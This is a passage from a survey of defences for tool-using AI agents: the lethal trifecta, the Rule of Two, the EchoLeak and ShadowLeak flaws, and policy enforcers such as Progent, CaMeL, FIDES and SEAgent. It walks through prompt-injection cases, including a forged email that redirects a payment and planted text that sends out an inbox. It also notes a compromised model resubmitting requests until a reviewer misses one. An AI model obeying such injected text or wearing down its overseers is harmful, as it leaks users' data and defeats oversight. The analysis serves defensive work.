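A single server can supply all three factors. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories and create pull requests that could leak private data. More often, users combine the factors themselves by connecting several systems. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, email, a customer support system and two project trackers. Each connection helps with daily work, and someone without technical training may not notice that together they let the contents of a support ticket affect how the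 agent uses the warehouse.

Willison considers a user who combines tools from five suppliers worse off than the customers of a single product. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws he had collected since 2023, usually by closing the outward channel, but nobody is in a position to do this for a user who combines tools. He also dismisses filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks, calling 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. In the estimate, such a filter would cut harmful actions by a factor of 20. That helps a lot if attackers send one email and give up, but much less if they keep trying until one gets through.

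The trifecta makes theft possible, but not necessarily likely. If f is close enough to zero, an agent with all three abilities may rarely leak anything. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* relays a remark by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic that the company should have called its auto mode results "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe this but still wants more independent confirmation. He plans to put more work into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because frontier models have proved so effective at finding ways through firewalls.

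OpenAI has taken the other approach for users at higher risk. Its Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits the outbound requests ChatGPT can make. OpenAI notes that injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, says the mode reduces functionality and is not meant for everyone. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

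### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on the trifecta and turns it into a design rule. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act autonomously and needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

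| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Theft of private data | Theft and harmful changes |
| What the agent can do with its access | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change something |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Supervise the agent |
| Unit | The tools a user has combined | One session |

The wider third property matters for payments. If a forged email leads the office assistant to pay the wrong account, the firm loses money even if no private data leaks. The Rule of Two, unlike the trifecta, covers this case because a payment changes something in a sensitive system.

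Meta gives three examples of agents that stay within the rule. A travel assistant reads the web and holds personal data, so a person confirms its bookings and payments. A research agent can send requests to any website, but its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent can change production systems, but it reads only material whose author Meta's filters can identify. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

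Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to its diagram, which originally labeled the combination of A and C "safe". He pointed out that untrusted text can cause harmful changes even if the agent has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only on systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

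The reply makes the rule consistent, but the rule now depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. It also defines the stakes in terms of the agent's own user, so a firm that looked only at its own systems might have classed AISI's test agents as lacking B, even though they acted against strangers on the live internet.

The exception for supervised agents is only as useful as the supervisor's ability to catch harmful actions. At stage three, the office assistant has all three properties, and the firm could nominally comply by asking the user to approve each action. If the user caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the other 86.4% would still go ahead. Meta requires the validation to be reliable and acknowledges that a compliant design can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

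Combinations also cause problems outside these two lists. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities (82.7%) appeared only when several tools ran together. The paper also shows why checking tools in pairs is not enough. If one tool may run in network zones X and Y, another in Y and Z, and a third in X and Z, any two share a zone, but no zone permits all three.

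Strict rules about combinations can make an agent much less useful. Schneider and colleagues applied their own rules to a catalog of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The default setting blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples, while a looser setting blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. Larger sets are more likely to contain a conflict. A firm that enforces such rules therefore has to split work among several agents or sessions, or accept that many tasks will stop.

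### EchoLeak

The best-known example of the trifecta is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that an outsider could exploit it by sending an email. Copilot could read the user's emails, spreadsheets and chats. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), data from those sources could leave in a request the attacker could observe.

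Exploiting EchoLeak required no user interaction and no privileges, according to the official entry reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), although Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described data leaving when someone clicked a link. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered related problems in May and had fixed the flaw by the time Aim disclosed it on June 11. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and the entry records no exploitation.

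All three parts of the trifecta were present, and removing any one would have prevented the theft. The Rule of Two would also have forbidden this design without human supervision. Approval prompts are one form of supervision, but they might not have helped, because they protect only actions that trigger them. The attack also didn't depend on permission to edit or delete anything. Microsoft rated the potential loss of confidentiality as high and the potential for unauthorized changes as low.

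EchoLeak also shows a weakness in the route count for the office assistant. The count included no outward channel at stage two because the assistant has no tool for sending. That is correct only if the window that displays its drafts cannot contact outside servers. In May 2026, researchers found a similar oversight in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening one of those messages could send data outside. An administrator who checks only the list of tools can easily miss such a channel.

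Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database disagreed about whether EchoLeak crossed a security boundary. Microsoft's rating, 9.3 out of 10, treats the flaw as affecting resources beyond the vulnerable component's authority. The database's rating, 7.5, treats the effects as staying within that authority. EchoLeak is also hard to classify under definitions of privilege escalation, because Copilot used access it legitimately had on behalf of someone who had none.

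One flaw that fits the trifecta is weak evidence for it as a general measure of risk. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a second flaw, ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail and the web. Researchers reported it in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it by early August, with no evidence of a campaign against real victims. Both cases show that theft is possible when an agent has all three abilities, but not how often it happens, because reports of flaws leave out agents that have the same abilities and never leak anything.

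### Scores that rank agents

Firms that have to rank hundreds of agents need some way to combine the factors, even without good data. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) lets the worst dimensions outweigh the rest. Its hypothetical tool-using agent averages only 2.08 but falls in the high-risk tier because it scores 3 on both system reach and the paths by which data can leave. This method is closer to the threshold view than averaging is, since low scores elsewhere do not cancel out a dangerous combination.

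*Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that financial firms score agents on impact (1 to 10), autonomy (1 to 5) and a weighted count of tools. It caps the tool count and proves that adding tools alone can never move an agent into a higher tier. The cap stops many harmless tools from making an agent look dangerous. But a single new tool can complete the trifecta, and the tier would then change only if someone reassessed the impact score, which managers assign by hand.

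The scheme also shows that the factors are hard to keep separate. An impact score of 10 means direct write access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so a lack of human review raises both the impact score and the autonomy score.

### Studies of more than one factor

Nobody seems to have varied connections, permissions and human review in the same experiment. The claim that their effects multiply is therefore an inference from studies that each varied one or two of them, using different models, tasks and measures of harm.

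The closest study is *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026), which combined several levels of permission checking with human review while keeping the same 12 tools and 13 tasks. In one simulation, an attacker fully controls the model and tries every attack in a library. The reviewer must approve the most severe actions. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the reviewer must also approve anything that changes data or sends it out. Harm is the severity of the worst action in each run, from 0 to 10, averaged over all runs.

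| Permission check | Harm without review | Harm with review | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 7.08 | 5.92 | 16% |
| Strict checks on the details of each call | 2.92 | 1.70 | 42% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 0.69 | 0.26 | 62% |

Review reduced harm most, in percentage terms, when permissions were already narrow. If the two factors multiplied, the percentage would be the same in every row. Review probably helped less with broad permissions because a compromised model can keep submitting requests until the reviewer misses one, and narrow permissions leave it fewer to submit. Against a weaker attacker, who had up to 25 attempts but did not control the model, the reductions were closer to equal, at 33%, 33%, 57% and 61%.

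The effect of human review also depends on which actions the reviewer sees. When permissions were tied to the task, asking a person to approve only the most severe actions changed nothing, because the permission check had already blocked every unauthorized one.

These results depend on a simulated reviewer. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, and that each earlier attempt or request cuts the catch rate by 7% of its current value. After ten, the rate falls to about 44%, before a further penalty for workload. They also tested the permission checks with two small open-weight models, but no people reviewed requests. The simulation is a good argument against assuming that review can make up for broad permissions, but its percentages should not be used in risk estimates.

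Real models can also respond differently to the same combination of factors. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested five models with two kinds of system prompt, each paired with familiar and new attacks, and ran 200 trials for each combination. For o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect of one factor depended on the other. The other three models made the harmful call too rarely to show whether the same was true of them. Neither factor was one of the three considered here, but a joint study of those three would need this kind of design.

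Such a study would need many attempts if the models resist most attacks. Two levels of each factor give eight combinations. At a success rate of 0.09%, it would take about 11,000 attempts to see ten successful attacks in one combination, or nearly 90,000 for all eight. Human review is even harder to include. In Anthropic's study, each session contained only one planted dangerous command, so 1,053 testers produced only 1,053 observations. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists as an open question when human oversight meaningfully reduces the risk from agents.

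## Access rules enforced outside the model

In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, permissions tied to the task prevented most of the harm even without human review. Several research groups have built systems that try to apply such permissions to working agents. The language model can only propose actions. Ordinary code checks each proposal against a set of rules, then runs it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

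These designs place a reference monitor, a concept from 1972, between the agent and its tools. If every call goes through the monitor and the rules do not permit sending mail, the office assistant cannot send any, whatever instructions an incoming email contains. But the rules cannot ensure that the assistant uses the permissions it does have as the user intended. If it may pay invoices, a rule that checks only the tool's name will not stop it from paying the wrong one. The designs differ mainly in how finely they divide permissions, because code can stop a misuse only if that misuse requires a permission the agent lacks.

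### Rules on individual tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a policy. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions, for example allowing payments only to a certain account. Rules that forbid take precedence, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason so that the agent can try something else.

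In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague mailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that message. The list calls for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's own chat account, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post messages. Once the agent looks up the account name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to send the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send mail, so the code blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

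A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the work goes on. That could put a model back in charge of access, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update that would allow even one new call counts as an expansion and needs approval, no matter how many other calls it removes. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore shrink but not grow, even if a hostile email has misled the model that writes the updates.

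With agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted instructions. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Attacks succeed less often against newer models even without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the share from 6.8% to 0.5%.

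These results provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee, because the system approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The protection came from the policies the model wrote. Even a policy written from the user's request alone and never updated brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have little to check. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, and the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

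Progent also assumes that the request is honest and that tool descriptions show what the tools do. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools that closely resembled legitimate ones. Progent does not try to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that makes an agent favor one seller among several valid choices. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing.

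### Permissions computed for each task

Progent adds its own rules on top of whatever access the agent's tokens give it. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, work with the OAuth scopes themselves and compute the smallest set that covers a planned task. The agent first submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope has already arranged each service's scopes in a hierarchy, in which one scope sits above another if it permits the same calls and more. It then chooses scopes by solving

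minimize Σ cost(v) · x_v, so that the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan

Here x_v is 1 if the solver picks scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of calls that v permits. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the smallest total, because many calls, including 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar, are available through several branches of the hierarchy. Xu found that some tasks have several minimal grants, and notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the solver's answer is unique.

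If the plan needs scopes that the agent lacks, MiniScope prompts the user, who can grant them once, for the session or permanently. The agent never holds the real credentials. A separate checker attaches them to a call after confirming that the granted scopes cover it. If a hostile email leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the user sees an unexpected request for full mailbox access. The user still has to notice that something is wrong, and no request appears if the original task already required that scope. MiniScope does not protect against a different call within the same scope, or the same call with different arguments.

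Zhu and colleagues measured how small MiniScope's permission grants were and how much computation and user approval they required. They did not measure how many attacks the grants stopped. On simulated requests for ten real services, MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulated three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

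They also tested language models on the solver's task. Commercial models found the smallest grant 70–83% of the time and open-weight models 20–34%. Xu's models did much better, but they chose from a list of ready-made grants, while these models had to assemble a grant from a service's documentation. The solver also found unnecessary permissions in six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude. One was ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which requested scopes that covered 50 methods when its functions needed only 32. It was advertised as read-only, but its scopes also allowed it to change and delete mail.

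MiniScope starts from the agent's plan, which hostile text may already have altered. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) instead describes a system that predicts the permissions from the task description before the agent starts. The system grants a permission only if it is within a fixed limit for the employee's department, a small language classifier classifies it as necessary for the task, and it does not complete a forbidden combination of permissions.

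Noyan wrote 600 tasks for a fictional company with 15 permissions and held back 100 of them for testing. The measure of exposure weights each permission from 1 to 3 by risk. Department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding the small classifier raised this to 84.4%, so most of the reduction came from looking at the task instead of the role. However, the measure also counts the removal of needed permissions as a reduction, and the classifier removed needed permissions in 21% of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, used in its place, did so in only 11% but granted unnecessary permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the classifier.

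Noyan decided before the tests that a system fit for real use should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and grant permissions with at least 90% precision. Neither model met this standard at any of the six threshold settings. The forbidden combinations added no measurable benefit while the classifier was working. With the classifier bypassed, they removed 11.5–13.6% of the exposure in three departments but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The classifier also relies on the task description, so if an attacker has tampered with the description, the classifier will grant whatever the false version calls for, up to the department's ceiling.

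*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes even narrower permissions, so that a request to send Bob $100 would authorize only that transfer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that it can be unclear how to divide a task so precisely, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more than the user intended.

Agents in these systems mostly discover a limit only when it blocks them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes showing the agent, as it plans, how much of its budget each permission would use. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within limits that its owner sets. Borrowing draws on the budget, which refills over time, and the agent can conserve it by returning permissions it no longer needs. The organization also lists combinations of permissions that the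 agent cannot hold, whatever its budget.

Permissions become more expensive as a session approaches the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is Meta's Rule of Two, which forbids an unsupervised agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to act on the outside world. If φ is the share of these three properties that the session has, the multiplier on the price is

s = 1/(1 − φ)

This gives 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. It would be infinite for all three, so the system refuses. A property stays with the session after the permission behind it expires, because what the agent has read remains in its context.

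A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the budget, so the spending limit holds even if the model ignores the prices. How well agents would use the prices is still an open question because the paper presents only a design and a research agenda. The models in Xu's experiment chose narrower grants more often once they could see how many operations each one allowed, which is encouraging.

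### Following the data

Even a permission limited to a single payment doesn't help if the bank account number comes from a forged email. To catch that, the system has to record where each value came from.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models and an interpreter to enforce access rules. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model turns the user's request into a plan, and a quarantined model extracts details from outside text. A hostile email can change an extracted value, but it cannot give the planning model an instruction. The interpreter runs the plan and makes all the tool calls. It stores each extracted value in a variable tagged with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, a short policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

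CaMeL's planning model cannot revise its plan based on what tools return, which rules out tasks such as carrying out an emailed to-do list. FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), relaxes this restriction. Like CaMeL, it hides untrusted text in variables, but its planner may read a variable when the task depends on the contents. After that, FIDES treats every decision the planner makes as influenced by untrusted text and restricts its later tool calls.

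Anything derived from untrusted data is itself untrusted, and only people who may read all of its sources may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases:

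- Trusted action: the call may run if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it, or any argument that the policy marks as needing trust.
- Permitted flow: the call may send data if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Calls that change something must satisfy the first policy. For calls that send data out, either is enough.

Suppose the office assistant runs on FIDES, and the user asks it to pay a supplier's €1,200 invoice if the goods have arrived.

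| Information | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to pay | User's request | Yes |
| Whether the goods arrived | Firm's delivery records | Yes |
| Amount | Supplier's email | No |
| Bank account | Supplier's email | No |

The planner can read the request and the delivery records and remain trusted, so its decision to pay is trusted too. A quarantined model extracts the amount and the account from the email, and the planner handles them only as variables. When the planner calls the payment tool, the policy accepts the decision to pay but rejects the account because it came from the email, however convincing the email was. The payment then stops or goes to the user for approval. If the plan takes the account from the firm's own supplier file instead, the policy accepts it.

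The amount also comes from the email. If the policy required only the account to be trusted, an inflated invoice would still go through, although the money would reach the real supplier. A stricter policy could require the amount to come from the purchase order.

Next, the assistant sends the supplier a confirmation. This is a permitted flow because the supplier may read the message. Suppose instead that the planner had opened the email, and text in it led the assistant to attach a contract that only the user and the legal department may read. The message would fail both policies. But the assistant could send the contract if the user had requested this before the planner opened any untrusted text, because the decision would then be trusted.

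Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the agent's setup can be trusted, and somebody has to label the sources correctly. If a fraudster has already changed the account in the supplier file, the payment goes through with a "trusted" label. Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted, so FIDES does not prevent overreach. Its formal guarantee of secrecy covers data that a call passes on directly, but an outsider may still learn something from the fact that a call happened. For example, a supplier who gets paid can infer that the firm has recorded the goods as received.

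FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo when given suitable policies. Attacks still succeeded when the policy checks were switched off, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

Systems of this kind complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than unprotected agents. Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the protected agents had to finish without human help, while an unprotected agent in real use would normally stop for approval before any consequential action. When they counted approvals instead, basic tracking of this kind reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, has access to the labels and policies while it plans, and it reduced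 approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It also completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available.

Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If the email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of giving ten approvals. But a user who vouches for an email without reading it also vouches for any instruction hidden in it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with an ordinary sandbox, which either permits or blocks outgoing mail. If it permits mail, sensitive data can leave in any plausible message, whereas CaMeL also checks where the data came from. The paper is more critical of the language CaMeL uses for its plans, a restricted form of Python that keeps features, such as dynamic typing, that make a program hard to analyze before it runs. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

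### Rules over the whole path

The office assistant passes its payments to a bookkeeping agent, and a check on only one agent's calls may miss information that agent received from the other. SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues built to prevent privilege escalation as they understand it, applies its rules to the whole path that information takes through agents, tools and databases.

In SEAgent, each agent, tool and database carries fixed labels that describe its security properties. As the agents work, SEAgent records their calls, the results and their messages to one another as a graph. Each policy uses the labels to describe a kind of path through the graph and specifies whether to allow the action, ask the user or block it. The policies are mandatory, which means that an agent cannot relax them, whatever it has read.

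In the invoice example, a firm might label the mail reader as a source of outside text and the payment service as able to move money. A policy could then require the user's confirmation for any path from outside text to a tool that moves money. It would apply even though one agent read the email and the other made the payment. If the firm later connected a chat service and gave it the same label as the mail reader, the policy would cover it without a new rule. But labels on tools are coarser than FIDES's labels on values, so SEAgent would probably ask for confirmation whenever the supplier's email was on the path, even if the account number came from the firm's own file.

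SEAgent also tracks context across several rounds of conversation, so an email the assistant read in the morning can still affect access decisions in the afternoon.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent in benchmark tests of planted instructions, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. Because SEAgent enforces fixed rules, this means that its policies blocked the path each tested attack took. The tests provide no evidence about paths that nobody thought to forbid. The result also depends on Ji and colleagues' assumption that tools come from a trusted source, since a dishonest tool might not behave as its label implies.

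SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent and raised few false alarms in most scenarios. With IsolateGPT, an earlier system that separates tools from one another but relies on a language model to plan, task success fell by up to 34%. In tests with several agents, SEAgent took about as long as the baseline and used over 38% fewer tokens, presumably because it passes on only selected context.

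*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks separately who authorized an action and where its data came from, and a call must pass both checks. An approval covers one exact call in one session, expires after a set time and permits a limited number of uses. If the recipient changes, the assistant needs a new approval. The firm can also authorize actions in advance, such as payments up to a limit per call and in total. The system accepts authorization only from the firm's settings and from real approval events in the program that runs the agent, so an email claiming that the director has already approved a payment has no effect.

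AGATE checks where data came from by looking for fragments of known sources in what the agent is about to send. It can miss content that the model has rewritten, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. It can also block legitimate copying. Six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios had at least one refusal.

Schneider and colleagues check the whole combination of tools before any of them runs. Each tool carries a policy that states the most sensitive data it handles, whether that data may leave the organization, where the tool may run and how long a session may last. For several tools together, the system takes the strictest value on each point. If C₀ is the classification of the input and Cᵢ the highest classification that tool i handles, the session's level is

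C = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ)

Adding a tool can therefore tighten the rules but never loosen them. A session classified as confidential or higher cannot include a tool that sends data outside, so an assistant that works with confidential contracts could not write to a supplier in the same session, even about a delivery date. While the session runs, the system tracks how sensitive the data actually is and ends the session before any call that would break the rules.

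By default, it also rejects any tool that lacks clearance for the session's level. The looser setting drops that requirement, which is why it blocked far fewer combinations in the catalog. Many possible combinations serve no real task, so the share of blocked work could be higher or lower than the share of blocked combinations.

### Who writes the policy

Somebody has to supply the policy that each of these systems enforces. SEAgent needs labels on tools, FIDES needs labels on data, and Schneider and colleagues' system needs a policy for every tool in the catalog. Progent gets its task rules from a language model, and Noyan's system gets part of its decision from a classifier. A skeptic could fairly say that these last two still rely on a model's judgement, but for the rule instead of the action.

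The move is still worthwhile. Progent's first policy is based only on the user's request and is set before the model reads anything from outsiders, and the solver catches any later attempt to widen it. It is also easier for a person to read a short policy before the work starts than to read hundreds of separate decisions. MiniScope takes its hierarchy from the vendors' documentation and has the solver choose the scopes, although the agent still writes the plan.

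A model that writes access rules can misread an honest request, and the code will then enforce the wrong policy. On ASB, 3.9% of attacks succeeded against Progent's model-written rules. Shi and colleagues report that handwritten rules can reduce that rate to zero, but these need an expert who knows the tasks in advance, which is seldom possible for a general assistant.

Follow-up requests make the problem harder, because hostile text that the agent has already read could influence the new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that restarting with an empty context is secure but discards useful information. They would prefer policy languages that let a program work out how each new rule changes the agent's overall permissions. Progent's solver does roughly this for tool calls.

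### Right action, wrong content

A rule can limit the assistant's replies to the supplier's address, but it can't easily stop the assistant from promising the wrong delivery date. Progent does not cover attacks on an agent's text output, so a hostile email could still distort a summary that the user relies on. FIDES can label the summary as untrusted, but the label records where a statement came from, not whether it is true.

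The best response is to put more of the content into arguments that code can check. If a payment must go to the account on file and match the amount in the purchase order, an attacker can change little. This works for accounts, amounts and recipients because a firm can list the acceptable values in advance. It works much less well for prose, and a person still has to read important letters.

### Agents that operate a screen

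Progent, CaMeL and FIDES all rely on tools with meaningful names and arguments, which agents that work through clicks and keystrokes lack.

One solution is to apply the rules to the web requests that an agent's clicks produce. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that does this for browser agents. Posting a comment and deleting a project produce different requests, regardless of how the agent moves the mouse. The website's developers have to specify what their requests mean, and predicting the right policy from a user's task is still a research problem. The method also offers little for desktop programs that make no web requests. For those, Shi and colleagues suggest confining an agent's clicks to certain applications or regions of the screen, but they leave this to future work.

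### What strict rules cost

Tight permissions can prevent an agent from finishing its work, or make it slower and more expensive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured these effects for 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with three attempts at each. Their strictest setting, which resembles the controls in many large firms, allowed network access only to listed sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The operating system enforced these limits, and the agents discovered them only when something failed.

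All 12 agents completed fewer tasks at a higher average cost. The table includes the smallest and largest change in each column.

| Model | Change in tasks completed (percentage points) | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | +21.4% |

Grok 4.5 lost the fewest tasks but cost far more to run, so a firm that chose an agent by its score in an open environment might choose badly for a restricted one. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution, and few agents stopped early. Small differences between agents mean little because each task was attempted only three times and no error margins were given.

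Impossible tasks explain only part of the loss. Seven of the 89 tasks required something that the strictest setting forbade, while the other 82 had at least one solution that complied with it. Those seven tasks are 7.9% of the total, so they can account for a loss of at most 7.9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore lost more than 10 points on tasks that were still possible. The scoring slightly exaggerates the losses because it rejected some valid solutions.

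For GPT-5.6 Luna, losing administrator rights alone accounted for 15.3 of the 18 points. This kind of restriction applies regardless of what a task needs. Permissions computed for each task should block less of the useful work, but only if the system predicts them correctly. Noyan's classifier failed to do so for 21% of tasks.

Explaining the limits to the agent might also help. Progent gives a reason for each refusal, and Prudentia, which has access to the rules in advance, completed more tasks without human help than FIDES did. The coding agents had to infer their limits from error messages.

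The protections also have drawbacks. Davidovich and colleagues cite 2.8 times as many tokens for CaMeL and a drop of several points in task success. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should report false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for this. Progent, FIDES and SEAgent all ran on AgentDojo, but with different policies and assumptions, so their attack rates do not show which is best.

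False refusals can also weaken security over time. A firm whose invoices are repeatedly blocked may widen its assistant's permissions, much as Claude Code users wrote broad rules to avoid approval prompts.
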